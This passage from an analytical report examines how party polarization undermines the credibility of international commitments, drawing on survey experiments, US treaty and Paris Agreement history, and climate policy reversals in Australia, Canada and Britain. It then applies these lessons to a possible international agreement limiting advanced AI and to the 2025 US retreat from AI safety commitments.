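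Democrats don't have a single position on AI either. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received help from Leading the Future, said after the election that federal law should preserve American innovation. Valerie Foushee, who defeated a more progressive Democrat with help from Public First, promised rules for chatbots and technical standards for AI systems. Neither position is close to Sanders's proposal to pause development.

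Each of the two readings fits part of the evidence. Opposition to a nearby data centre looks like a valence issue, because majorities in both parties share it and politicians in both have begun to follow. National regulation looks more like a position issue while Trump opposes it. An international treaty could become one even more easily, because Republican voters were already less keen on working with other countries.

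The new Congress will soon provide better evidence. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the vote that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever did pass. Democrats will need Republican support for any law, including one like the testing bill Thune and Klobuchar discussed. The valence reading will look stronger if Republicans back such a bill and Democrats accept it. But Democrats could instead hold out for a tougher bill that they know Trump will veto, which would keep AI as a campaign issue for 2028.

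## How does party division weaken a country's international promises?

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to last through several American elections. A country that slowed its own AI companies in return for American restraint would lose out if the next president let American companies speed up again. Its leaders would therefore have to predict what later American governments will do, even if they trusted the present one. A credible commitment is a promise that other states expect a country to keep after its government changes.

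### Why democracies seemed reliable

Political scientists have tended to think that democracies keep their international promises better than dictatorships do, even though elections regularly replace the people who made those promises.

Other countries believe a leader's promise partly because voters can punish the leader for breaking it. James Fearon developed this idea in a 1994 article on international crises and called the political penalty "audience costs". A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home, so rivals have reason to believe a threat from a leader who must face voters. Fearon wrote about threats, but the same reasoning applies to promises.

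Involving legislatures also makes international promises more reliable. *America Is Back—but for How Long?*, by the political scientist Rachel Myrick (2021), describes research by Lisa Martin, who found that countries were more likely to carry out an agreement if their legislature had taken part in the negotiations. In the European Union, parliaments that joined in early put EU directives into effect more reliably, even if they had been sceptical of European integration. Legislative approval can also reassure other governments. Opposition parties have good reason to criticise a leader's foreign policy, so their support for it suggests that it will survive if they take power.

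Democracies tend to change their foreign policies gradually, whereas a coup can reverse a dictatorship's alliances overnight. A newly elected party usually accepts most of the agreements its predecessor made with other countries, as long as the two parties do not disagree too much about foreign policy.

### How polarization erodes these advantages

Kenneth Schultz's *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), as summarised by the Niskanen Center, identifies four problems. Presidents struggle to take risky steps such as signing treaties because they lack support from the other party. The parties cannot agree on the lessons of past failures. Allies and rivals doubt American commitments because policy swings when a new party takes office. Foreign powers can exploit the division by helping one side, as Russia did in the 2016 election.

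Disagreement about past failures would especially damage an AI agreement, because its rules would need frequent revision as the technology changed. In *America's Polarization Is a Foreign Policy Problem, Too*, Walt (2019) gives the example of the Iraq War. Democrats blame President George W. Bush for starting it, while Republicans blame President Obama for withdrawing too early. If an AI company evaded a limit on training, the parties might similarly disagree about whether the limit had been too weak or should never have existed.

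Myrick's book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) argues that polarization weakens the constraints that once made democracies reliable. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) describes one of the book's experiments on voters. Before the 2024 presidential election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine an international crisis. Half read about a response by President Kamala Harris and half about a response by President Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a policy from their own party's president and disapprove of the same policy from the other party's, and this was especially true of strong partisans.

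If voters judge a decision mainly by who made it, a president can abandon the other party's agreement without losing much support. The experiment tested responses to a crisis, though, not to broken promises. Bäcker-Peral and Park (2023), in *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization*, address promises more directly, using four survey experiments to test whether partisanship changes American voters' commitment to defend South Korea. Later researchers take their results as evidence that polarization could stop the United States from keeping its promises to allies.

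Polarization can also give presidents a reason to break agreements. Myrick argues that voters who dislike the other party reward leaders for undoing its work, and that dismantling Obama's achievements was the one unifying theme of Trump's first-term foreign policy. Walt adds that each party has an incentive to pursue its most ambitious and controversial projects while it holds power, so policy swings become larger as well as more frequent.

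### Treaties, statutes and weaker promises

American presidents can make an international promise in several legal forms, which differ in who must approve them and how they end.

| Form | Who must approve it | How a later government can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote | The president gives notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause |
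| Statute that approves or carries out an agreement | Majorities in both chambers, usually including 60 senators to end debate, and the president | Congress repeals it, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto |
| Executive agreement | The president | The next president gives notice |
| Political declaration, with no legal force | The president or other officials | The next government stops following it |

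A treaty is the hardest of these promises to make, but it can be easier to leave than to enter. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them. President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who held the power to end treaties. Later presidents have also left treaties on their own authority. Congress tried to prevent this in 2023 by barring presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, but it is unclear whether courts would enforce such a law.

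A treaty's main protection is therefore political. A president whose party holds 53 of the Senate's 100 seats needs at least 14 senators from the other party to reach 67 votes. A later president from that other party would have to repudiate those senators' votes to withdraw from the treaty.

If Congress wrote limits on AI training into American law, companies would have to obey them until Congress changed the law, even if a president withdrew from the international agreement. But a president who opposed the limits could still enforce them weakly.

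Senate approval of treaties has become much harder to win, and a former career diplomat writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) says it was nearly impossible by the Obama administration. In 2012 Bob Dole, a former Republican leader who had been disabled since the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support a UN treaty on the rights of disabled people. The treaty was modelled largely on an American law that President George H. W. Bush had signed. The Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor, five votes short of the two-thirds required.

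Presidents who expect to lose such votes choose executive agreements or political declarations instead. In a talk reported in The Daily Evergreen's *Professor talks political polarization, foreign policy*, Schultz said that, as a result, presidents break the executive agreements of predecessors from the other party, and allies come to see the United States as unreliable.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 followed this pattern. Obama's officials at first expected some moderate Republicans to support it. But as the 2016 Republican primary approached, 47 Republican senators sent Iran's leaders an open letter calling the deal a "mere executive agreement" that a later president could reverse. Iran's foreign minister replied that the letter undermined the credibility of thousands of similar agreements. Obama made the deal as a political commitment without Republican support, and Trump left it in 2018.

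Some disagreement at home can help a negotiator, who can say that Congress will reject a less favourable deal. Myrick argues that the Iran talks show how extreme polarization removes this advantage. A foreign government gains nothing by offering more to win over senators who will oppose any deal.

The Iran deal probably failed more because of partisan opposition than because of its weaker legal form. Presidents use executive agreements for deals that the other party opposes, and that opposition makes a later withdrawal likely whatever the form. If the Senate had somehow approved the deal as a treaty, it might still have failed.

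### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how much party division can matter to a foreign government. Suppose the United States makes a deal and then holds three presidential elections. The deal's opponents have an even chance of winning each one. If its supporters win, they keep the deal with probability 0.95, since even they may change their minds.

In a country with little party division, opponents who win keep the deal with probability 0.9. The chance that it survives one election is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.925. In a divided country, opponents keep it with probability 0.3, which lowers the chance of surviving one election to 0.625. Cubing each figure gives the chance of surviving all three elections.

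Suppose a foreign partner must give up 4 units of value at the start and receives 10 units only if the deal survives all three elections.

| | Little party division | Deep party division |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that opponents keep the deal | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that it survives one election | 0.925 | 0.625 |
| Chance that it survives three elections | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit to the partner | 7.9 | 2.4 |
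| Average benefit minus the cost of 4 | 3.9 | −1.6 |

The partner accepts the deal with the less divided country but refuses the same deal with the divided one, even if it fully trusts the current president. To change its mind, the United States would have to reduce the partner's cost below 2.4, so the divided country has to give up more to get the same agreement. On the same terms, the partner would accept only if it thought opponents were at least 52% likely to keep the deal.

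The partner's decision also depends on how many elections take place before the benefit arrives. If it arrived after one election, its average value in the divided country would be 6.25 and the partner would accept. If it arrived after two, the average would fall to 3.9, slightly less than the cost. Party division therefore does the most damage to agreements that require a sacrifice now in return for safety many years later.

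The example assumes that each election is independent of the last and that a deal never returns once it ends. Real parties may grow used to an agreement and keep it, or its supporters may revive it after they return to power.

### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The US commitment to the Paris Agreement ended and returned in this way. Obama knew that nearly all Republican senators would reject a climate treaty, so he joined Paris in 2016 as an executive agreement. Negotiators had helped him by making each country's emissions target non-binding.

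| President | Decision | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Joined in September 2016 | November 2016 |
| Trump | Announced withdrawal in June 2017 | November 2020 |
| Biden | Rejoined in January 2021 | February 2021 |
| Trump | Ordered withdrawal in January 2025 | January 2026 |

The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took more than three years because countries could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year. It took effect the day after Trump lost the 2020 election, and Biden reversed it within months. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the second withdrawal took only a year. A longer notice period in an AI agreement would give other countries more time to prepare for an American exit, and leave more time for an American election that might prevent it.

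American University's *How Does Polarization Impact US Foreign Policy?* (2024) cites these swings on climate as a reason for foreign leaders to doubt American commitments. But Trump ordered both exits, so they may reflect his own views as much as polarization. The longer record adds a little support for polarization as a cause. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 after the Clinton administration had signed it, and both Democratic presidents since have supported international climate agreements.

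Stronger legal forms have not fully protected climate commitments either. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved in 1992, when the parties still broadly agreed on climate. The commitment had lasted more than 30 years, far longer than either period of US membership in the Paris Agreement, but Senate approval did not prevent withdrawal once the Republican Party had changed its position.

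Almost every other country stayed in the Paris Agreement each time the United States left. Countries choose their own targets, so they lost little by staying. A rival state would have to give up much more under an agreement to stop building the most powerful AI systems, so it might not stay if the United States left.

### Do foreign audiences notice?

Treaties that governments never propose leave no record, so researchers have used surveys to find out whether party division makes foreigners less willing to make agreements with a country. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed 2,008 British adults in October 2018 and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed on policies such as abortion, guns and taxes. Another read that they increasingly disliked each other,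 to the point of not wanting their children to marry across party lines. A control group read nothing about polarization.

Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale. All the statements are worded positively in the table, so a higher score means a better opinion. An asterisk marks an effect significant at the 5% level.

| Statement | Control group average | Effect of reading about policy disagreement | Effect of reading about mutual dislike |
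|---|---|---|---|
| The US would help if Britain's security were threatened | 4.75 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| The US maintains its commitments to foreign countries | 3.24 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Britain should join the US in future agreements | 4.33 | −0.18* | −0.03 |
| The US will be a reliable future partner | 3.85 | −0.22* | −0.08 |
| The US does what is right in international politics | 3.29 | −0.20* | −0.08 |
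| Britain should look to the US for global leadership | 3.10 | −0.17 | +0.01 |

Myrick concludes that polarization makes allies more reluctant to enter new agreements but does not make them doubt existing ones. That would make an AI agreement harder to reach, since any such agreement would be new. However, the contrast is less clear than the significance tests suggest. Reading about policy disagreement lowered confidence in American military help by 0.13 points and support for future agreements by 0.18. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.17, so the two effects could be the same size.

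The effects were also small, at about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. People who read about policy disagreement were 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable future partner. But the treatment was only a few sentences long, and British opinion of the United States was already low during Trump's first term. Most people in the control group thought the United States no longer kept its commitments.

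Governments, not ordinary citizens, negotiate treaties. In *Featured Graduate Student Research*, Myrick reports a companion survey of 150 British members of parliament. Those who read about American polarization were 10 percentage points more likely to be uncertain what American foreign policy would look like in a decade. Chance could easily produce a difference that large with so few respondents. By a rough calculation, the margin of error would be about 16 points even if she had split them into only two groups.

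A larger experiment found stronger effects. For *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) asked about 6,000 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States in August 2024 to imagine an American government in 2028. They randomly varied the president's party, whether the president was moderate or extreme, which party controlled Congress, and whether the public was polarized. Describing the public as highly polarized lowered the share with a favourable view of the government by 17.6 points, and the share who thought America's promise to protect against nuclear threats was reliable by 5.3 points.

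The president's party made no significant difference to either result. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, doubts about American reliability could therefore outlast a change of party in Washington. Public polarization also affected favourability more than an extreme president did, which supports the fear that sorting voters by party could damage American credibility even if politicians stayed moderate.

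These results probably overstate what happens outside a survey. The researchers taught respondents what polarization meant and tested them on it before asking for their opinions, whereas most people abroad pay far less attention to American public opinion. They also calculated their margins of error by grouping respondents by country, which tends to make results look too precise when there are only five groups. The effect on trust in the promise was less than a third of the effect on liking the government, so foreigners can dislike a divided country's politics and still expect it to defend them.

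All these surveys asked people in friendly countries, but an agreement on advanced AI would probably need China. Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, ran a survey experiment there and examined how rival governments behaved after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They found no robust evidence that American polarization makes rivals more assertive. Polarization may still make rivals hesitate to sign a deal, which the study did not test.

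### When party division matters less

When a divided country does approve an agreement, its approval can be unusually persuasive. If the parties oppose each other on almost everything but 67 senators still approve a treaty, foreign governments learn that it has support on both sides. They would learn less from the same vote in a less divided Senate, because senators might have been deferring to the president. A few Republican votes for an AI treaty could therefore add more to its credibility now than they would have in 1992.

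Treaties can still win votes from both parties. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, despite the parties' division over climate policy. American manufacturers had developed substitutes and wanted to sell them abroad. AI companies would have no such reason to support a treaty that simply stopped them from building their most profitable products.

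Many American commitments also outlast changes of government. Friedman (2024), in *The Myth of a Bipartisan Golden Age for U.S. Foreign Policy*, argues that the consensus built under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower remains, and that people exaggerate how united the parties used to be. Walt agrees with the second point. Republicans accused Democrats of losing China to communism in the 1940s, and the parties fought over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, yet the United States kept its main alliances throughout.

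Votes in Congress give this view some support. In the Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*, the political scientist Jordan Tama reports that his study of important votes from 1991 to 2020 found the parties voting together more often on foreign policy than on domestic policy, though less often over time. Myrick also finds that American foreign policy is less polarized than that of many other democracies, such as South Korea and Israel, and that defence spending, sanctions and technological competition still have support in both parties.

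Broad averages are a poor guide to any particular agreement, however. The commitments that survive are usually those neither party wants to end. A foreign government considering an AI treaty would care much more about whether the parties were divided over AI than about how often they agreed on defence budgets.

A carefully designed deal can also reduce how much a partner needs to trust the United States. In the invented example, the partner gives up everything at the start and receives everything at the end. Suppose instead the two countries exchange benefits in four equal stages, one before the first election and one after each election the deal survives. At each stage the partner gives up 1 and receives 2.5, and it stops if the United States leaves. In the deeply divided country, the partner can expect about 2.26 stages (1 + 0.625 + 0.39 + 0.24) and a gain of 1.5 from each, or 3.4 in total.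 It now accepts a deal it would have refused before, with no change in American politics.

Verification helps make such an exchange possible because each side can check that the other has kept its part before taking the next step. Inspectors could check whether American companies were respecting a limit on AI training this month, though not whether the next president would keep it. If the companies stopped complying, inspections could shorten the time that a partner kept restraining itself alone.

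Some concessions on AI are harder to divide into stages. A country that pauses its research for two years cannot get those years back if the United States then leaves the deal, and its companies may have fallen behind. Preventing a catastrophe may also require the agreement to last. If a dangerous system could appear soon after the limits ended, several years of cooperation would only have delayed the danger. Staged exchange therefore suits limits that countries can quickly reverse, such as a cap on the size of training runs, better than it suits dismantling facilities or giving up a technical lead.

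### How observers abroad read the division over AI

There is little evidence yet of how foreign governments view American division over AI. Five days after the 2026 midterms, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times interviewed analysts for *US political divisions cloud AI industry outlook* (2026). Bao Jianyun, who studies international politics at Renmin University of China, said that long political disputes could make American policy less consistent and create uncertainty for businesses. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, thought competing political interests could leave companies unsure which policies to expect.

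Both were discussing investment and supply chains, not whether China could trust an American promise to limit AI. A state newspaper also has an interest in presenting the United States as divided. Still, a treaty partner would face the same kind of uncertainty, since a company planning a data centre and a government considering a treaty both have to guess what American policy will be in several years.

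American polls could help a foreign government somewhat in guessing whether a later president would keep an agreement. One signed by a Democratic president could pass to a Republican whose voters mostly preferred that the United States act alone. A Democrat who inherited the same agreement from a Republican would have fewer reasons to abandon it.

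## Did party division undo climate policy in Australia and Canada?

Party division undid some climate policy in both countries. Australia's conservatives repealed their rivals' carbon price in 2014, and Canada's conservatives withdrew Canada from the Kyoto Protocol. But in 2025 a centre-left Liberal government in Canada ended the consumer carbon charge that an earlier Liberal government had introduced.

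| Policy or commitment | Who made it | Who ended it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price, 2012 | Labor | The Coalition, 2014 | Several climate agencies, a reduced renewable energy target, membership of climate treaties |
| Canada's Kyoto target, ratified 2002 | Liberals | Conservatives, announced 2011 | Membership of the UN Framework Convention, a weaker voluntary target |
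| Canada's consumer carbon charge, 2019 | Liberals | Liberals, 2025 | The carbon price on industry, membership of the Paris Agreement |

### Australia

Both of Australia's main parties promised emissions trading (cap and trade) in the 2007 election. John Howard, prime minister for the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties, had announced his own scheme but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The parties were therefore closer on domestic policy than on the treaty. Labor's Kevin Rudd won and ratified Kyoto on his first day in office.

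In 2009 the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull, negotiated the details of an emissions trading scheme with Rudd's government. Many of his colleagues objected, and on 1 December the party replaced him with Tony Abbott by 42 votes to 41. The next day the Senate rejected the scheme, 41 to 33. Nearly all Coalition senators voted against it, as did the five Greens, who thought it too weak. Two Liberals voted for it, and it would have passed 38 to 36 if the Greens had done the same.

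Those involved disagree about who started the break. Kousser and Tranter (2018), in *The influence of political leaders on climate change attitudes*, quote Andrew Southcott, a Liberal member of parliament, as saying that politicians were reacting to rural voters worried about the economy. Penny Wong, who had negotiated for Labor, blamed hard-liners inside the Liberal Party. Either way, the decisive vote took place in a closed party meeting. Kellow (2017) writes that climate policy helped bring down Howard's government, Rudd, his successor Julia Gillard, and two Liberal leaders.

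Gillard had promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. She then needed the Greens and independents to form a government, and agreed to a carbon price. It began in July 2012, charging several hundred large emitters A$23 a tonne. Abbott campaigned against it as a tax on everyone and won the 2013 election. The Senate rejected his repeal in March 2014 and again on 10 July, then passed it a week later, according to News Sniffer's *Carbon tax repealed*.

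An unlikely group of senators blocked Abbott's attempts to abolish several influential climate agencies (Workman and Talberg 2016, *Timeline*). His government reduced the renewable energy target in 2015 but did not scrap it.

Australia's international position changed less than its domestic policy. Abbott's government stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and set a target of cutting emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2030. Turnbull, by then prime minister, ratified the Paris Agreement in 2016. However, staying in the agreement required little of the Coalition, because Paris targets are not binding.

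Australian policy changed again after further changes of party leadership and government. In 2021 Scott Morrison's Coalition government adopted a goal of net zero emissions by 2050, meaning that Australia would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. Labor won in 2022 and wrote both that goal and a 43% cut in emissions by 2030 into law. TRT World's *Australia's lower house okays law to speed carbon emission cuts* reports that the lower house passed the bill 89 to 55, after Australia had already registered the 2030 target with the United Nations.

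After a heavy election defeat in May 2025, first the Nationals and then the Liberals dropped net zero. The Liberal leader, Sussan Ley, said a Liberal government would remove both emissions targets from the law but stay in the Paris Agreement, Argus Media reports. Julia Dehm, a legal academic, replied that the plan conflicted with the agreement, under which each new target should go further than the last. She also warned that Australia's reputation would suffer without bipartisan support, according to Liberal.gr's *Αυστραλία*.

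By September 2026 the Coalition, now led by Angus Taylor, had gone further and planned to repeal the whole 2022 climate act and remove the safeguard mechanism, which makes large industrial sites keep their emissions below a falling limit or buy credits (MacroBusiness, *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing*, 2026). It promised to scrap these and other climate policies within 30 days of taking office, though it had introduced one of them itself, as Hannam (2026) notes in *Dumb and desperate*.

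State politics moved the same way. In June 2026 the New South Wales Coalition abandoned much of a renewable energy plan that it had designed in government and Labor had continued, according to Renew Economy's *NSW Coalition proposes to dump biggest REZ, and create city zones instead*.

The federal Coalition was still in opposition in late 2026, so its promises had not changed national law. Official projections from November 2026, reported in HeadTopics' *Australia's emissions fall 6.2 million tonnes*, put emissions 42% below the 2005 level by 2030, close to the target. They put emissions only 48% below that level by 2035, although Labor had promised a cut of 62–70%. Other countries therefore had reason to doubt the 2035 promise even if Labor stayed in power.

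### Canada

Canada's parties disagreed about Kyoto from the start. In December 2002 the House of Commons voted to ratify it by 195 to 77, with the two conservative parties of the time opposed. The Liberal government promised to bring average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level, but it never had a plan that could do so. When it lost office in early 2006, emissions were about a quarter above the 1990 level.

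The new Conservative prime minister, Stephen Harper, had no majority in parliament, so in 2007 the opposition parties were able to pass a law ordering his government to meet Canada's Kyoto target. A federal court ruled the next year that judges could not enforce it. After Harper won a majority, his environment minister, Peter Kent, announced in December 2011 that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. Kent said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on emissions credits from other countries, and that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. The cabinet could withdraw without a vote in parliament, and a legal challenge failed. The withdrawal took effect a year after the announcement.

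Party division only partly explains Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol. A Liberal government would also have missed the target, though it might have stayed in the treaty and admitted failure. The Conservatives kept Canada in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and adopted a voluntary target of 17% below the 2005 level by 2020.

Justin Trudeau's Liberals, elected in 2015, kept the previous government's 2030 target at first and concentrated on domestic policy. A 2018 law created two carbon prices for provinces without adequate systems of their own. One was a charge on fuels such as petrol and natural gas, starting at C$20 a tonne in April 2019. The government returned most of the money to households. The other price applied to large industrial emitters.

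Canada's Conservatives fought the consumer carbon charge but mostly accepted the Paris Agreement. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, the House of Commons voted 277 to 1 to reaffirm Canada's support, with one Conservative opposed. In the 2021 election, the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, proposed a consumer carbon price of his own. He lost, and his colleagues removed him a few months later. Pierre Poilievre then won the leadership and made "axe the tax" his main slogan.

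The Liberals then weakened their own policy. In October 2023 Trudeau suspended the charge on home heating oil for three years. This mainly helped Atlantic Canada, where the party held many seats, and people elsewhere who heated with gas asked why they still had to pay. By early 2025 Trudeau was resigning and the Conservatives had a large lead in the polls. His successor, Mark Carney, had long supported carbon pricing but said the consumer charge had become too divisive. On his first day as prime minister, 14 March 2025, he set it to zero from 1 April. The Liberals won the election four weeks after the charge ended.

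British Columbia's centre-left government ended the province's consumer carbon tax on the same day. A centre-right government had introduced the tax in 2008.

Carney kept the industrial carbon price and stayed in the Paris Agreement. In November 2025 he made a deal with Alberta, the main oil-producing province, to raise its industrial price toward C$130 a tonne. In return, the federal government gave up a planned cap on oil and gas emissions and backed a new pipeline. Canada still has its Paris commitment, but it has dropped or traded away several of the policies meant to fulfil it.

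### Did voters follow their leaders?

Turnbull's return gave researchers a rare chance to test the influence of a conservative leader who favoured climate policy. Kousser and Tranter used a national postal survey of 1,211 Australians in 2015 and 2016. Half the respondents received questions that named party leaders and their positions, and the other half received the same questions without the names. One question was about emissions trading, which both Turnbull and the Labor leader, Bill Shorten, had favoured. The other was about the renewable energy target, which Shorten wanted to keep and Abbott's government wanted to reduce.

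| Support among each party's supporters | Leaders not named | Leaders named |
|---|---|---|
| **Emissions trading (leaders agreed)** | | |
| Labor | 89.3% | 79.6% |
| Coalition | 49.0% | 57.9% |
| Gap | 40.3 points | 21.7 points |
| **Keeping the renewable target (leaders disagreed)** | | |
| Labor | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| Coalition | 69.9% | 54.3% |
| Gap | 12.5 points | 29.9 points |

Disagreement between the leaders had the clearer effect. Coalition support for the renewable target fell by almost 16 points, a statistically significant drop. The 9-point rise in Coalition support for emissions trading was not statistically significant on its own. The gap across all the party groups narrowed significantly, but this result lost its statistical significance when Kousser and Tranter controlled for whether people believed that humans cause climate change.

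Agreement between the leaders also did not make emissions trading more popular overall. About 70% of the whole sample supported it whether or not the leaders were named, because support fell among Labor and Greens supporters as it rose among Coalition supporters. Kousser and Tranter suggest that Turnbull's backing made the scheme look less ambitious to people on the left. Losing a tenth of one party's supporters to gain a tenth of the other's may still be worthwhile for a treaty that must outlast a change of government.

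The experiment shows that leaders can move voters, but it doesn't show that they did so in 2009. Southcott's account, in which rural voters moved first, could also be right. Most respondents had heard about these policies for years, which probably made the effects smaller than they would be on a new issue.

The Canadian government hoped that rebates would persuade voters to support its carbon charge, whatever their party leaders said. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited evidence that carbon tax rebates have increased public support*, found little sign that they did. They surveyed 3,313 people in five provinces just before the charge began, and 899 of them answered all five rounds up to May 2020. By official estimates, about 80% of households received more in rebates than they paid in carbon charges. Yet in Ontario, where the charge applied, overall support for carbon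 pricing ended within two percentage points of where it started. At the end, 75% of Liberal supporters there backed it, compared with 32% of Conservatives.

Only 55% of Ontario respondents knew they had received a rebate, and the average guess at its size was C$149, when the true average was C$217. The researchers then showed a random half of 605 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock tax return with their own rebate on it. Their support for the charge did not change, but they became more likely to think they were losing money. The increase was concentrated among Conservatives.

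A similar test had a better result in Switzerland, where 85% of respondents did not know that a carbon tax reduced their health insurance bills. Telling respondents about the reduction modestly raised support for the existing tax, but not for a higher one. The Swiss tax was older and less prominent than the Canadian charge, which had just been a major issue in a national election. People may accept new information about a policy more readily before they connect it with a party.

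The Canadian study ended when the charge was C$30 a tonne. By 2024 it was C$80, and years of high inflation had made people more sensitive to prices, so the study cannot show why the charge later became so unpopular. The government tried one obvious remedy in 2022, when it began paying the rebate every three months instead of through annual tax returns, but the charge was still scrapped.

### Costs, regions and leaders

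In 2025 Carney's government removed the consumer charge, which drivers paid at the petrol station, but kept the industrial price, which most voters never saw. This is the clearest evidence that visible costs matter. The parties' general positions on climate cannot explain the difference. Limits on training advanced AI would fall mainly on companies, so they would be more like the industrial price, unless companies could persuade the public that the limits were depriving people of jobs or better products.

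Low visibility does not protect a policy permanently, however. The Coalition created Australia's safeguard mechanism, which does not bill households, but now promises to abolish it. It had also moved away from climate policy while few voters were thinking about the subject. In late 2026 only 4% of Australians named climate and the environment as their top issue, according to HeadTopics' *Andrew Bragg Backs All Energy Forms in Climate Speech to Minerals Council*. Public attention may help to divide parties, but they can stay divided after it fades.

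Opposition is strongest in coal and oil regions, but these industries do not fully explain the division between parties. In Saskatchewan, an oil-producing province, only 13% of Conservatives supported carbon pricing at the end of the Canadian study, compared with 32% in Ontario. But Ontario produces almost no oil, and its parties' supporters were still 43 points apart. The difference between parties remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person stood to pay. Coal also cannot explain the timing of Australia's split, because the country had as much coal in 2007, when both parties wanted emissions trading, as in 2009.

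A change of leader fits the timing much better. If one Liberal had voted the other way in December 2009, Turnbull might have kept the leadership and passed the scheme with Labor. But his later career shows that a party's position can become hard for its leader to change. As prime minister from 2015 he left Abbott's climate policy largely in place, and in 2018 he lost the leadership again after trying to include an emissions target in an energy plan. O'Toole's removal in Canada is similar, though he had also just lost an election.

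Partisan sorting explains Australia's 2014 repeal better than Canada's. Abbott's own supporters were sceptical of carbon pricing and rewarded him for opposing it. Carney's supporters mostly favoured it, but he dropped the carbon charge because he needed votes from beyond his base. Party conflict still contributed, since Poilievre's campaign had made the charge a reason to vote against the Liberals.

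This affects the earlier invented example of an American deal, which assumed that supporters who won an election would keep the deal with probability 0.95. If opponents made the deal so unpopular that this probability fell to 0.6, its chance of surviving one election in the deeply divided country would fall from 0.625 to 0.45 (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3), and its chance of surviving three would fall from 24% to 9%. Foreign governments would have to consider whether the deal's supporters would win and what they might give up to do so.

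### Britain's Climate Change Act

Agreement between parties on climate policy can last for years, as it did in Britain. The Climate Change Act of 2008 legally required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. The House of Commons gave the bill final approval by 463 votes to 3, according to AEF's *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are 'taken account of'* (2008). A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019.

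The lopsided votes made support look firmer than it was. An earlier vote on the bill went 344 to 3, but far fewer than a third of Conservative members voted for it, as Challen (2008) complained in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]*. Challen, a Labour member, already feared the Conservatives would retreat from their environmental promises. To judge whether a commitment will last, a foreign government should count the members who stay away as well as those who vote against it.

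Seventeen years later, in October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. Bloomberg (2025) compared her party's shift with that of Australia's Liberals the following month. The Conservatives were in opposition, so the act stayed in force under Labour. By then British emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level and the country's last coal power station had closed. Repealing the act would remove the duty to make further cuts but would not reopen the coal stations.

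## Why did the United States retreat from AI safety commitments in 2025 when the public was not divided?

The United States retreated because a new president wanted to undo his predecessor's AI policy and could do most of that without Congress. Voters had not asked for the change. In 2025 Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI, and most people in both parties wanted strict regulation. The retreat therefore weakens the case that partisan sorting among voters is what makes American promises unreliable.

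### What the administration dropped

President Trump and his officials took six main steps in 2025. Most of them ended or refused something that Congress had not put into law.

| Date in 2025 | Step | What it ended or refused | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revoked President Biden's AI order | A duty on some companies to report safety tests | Executive order |
| 11 February | The US refused to sign the Paris summit statement | A new list of shared principles | Political declaration |
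| 3 June | The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute | The institute's broad safety mission | Department policy |
| 23 July | The White House published its AI Action Plan | Federal rules that might slow AI companies | Regulations and agency policy |
| 24 September | A US official rejected centralized control of AI at the United Nations | A possible future commitment | None yet |
| 11 December | Trump signed an order against state AI laws | Federal tolerance of state rules | State laws, which the order could not repeal |

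Of the federal measures, only Biden's order placed a legal duty on companies. It used a Cold War law on defence production to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Revoking the order did not cancel everything agencies had done under it, so three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order required officials to find every action taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the goal of "global AI dominance".

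At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which 58 countries, including China, supported, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The statement has no legal force and contains little about safety beyond praise for earlier summits in Britain and South Korea. The United States had signed declarations at both and never formally withdrew from them. Refusing to sign in Paris did less damage to its credibility than breaking those commitments would have.

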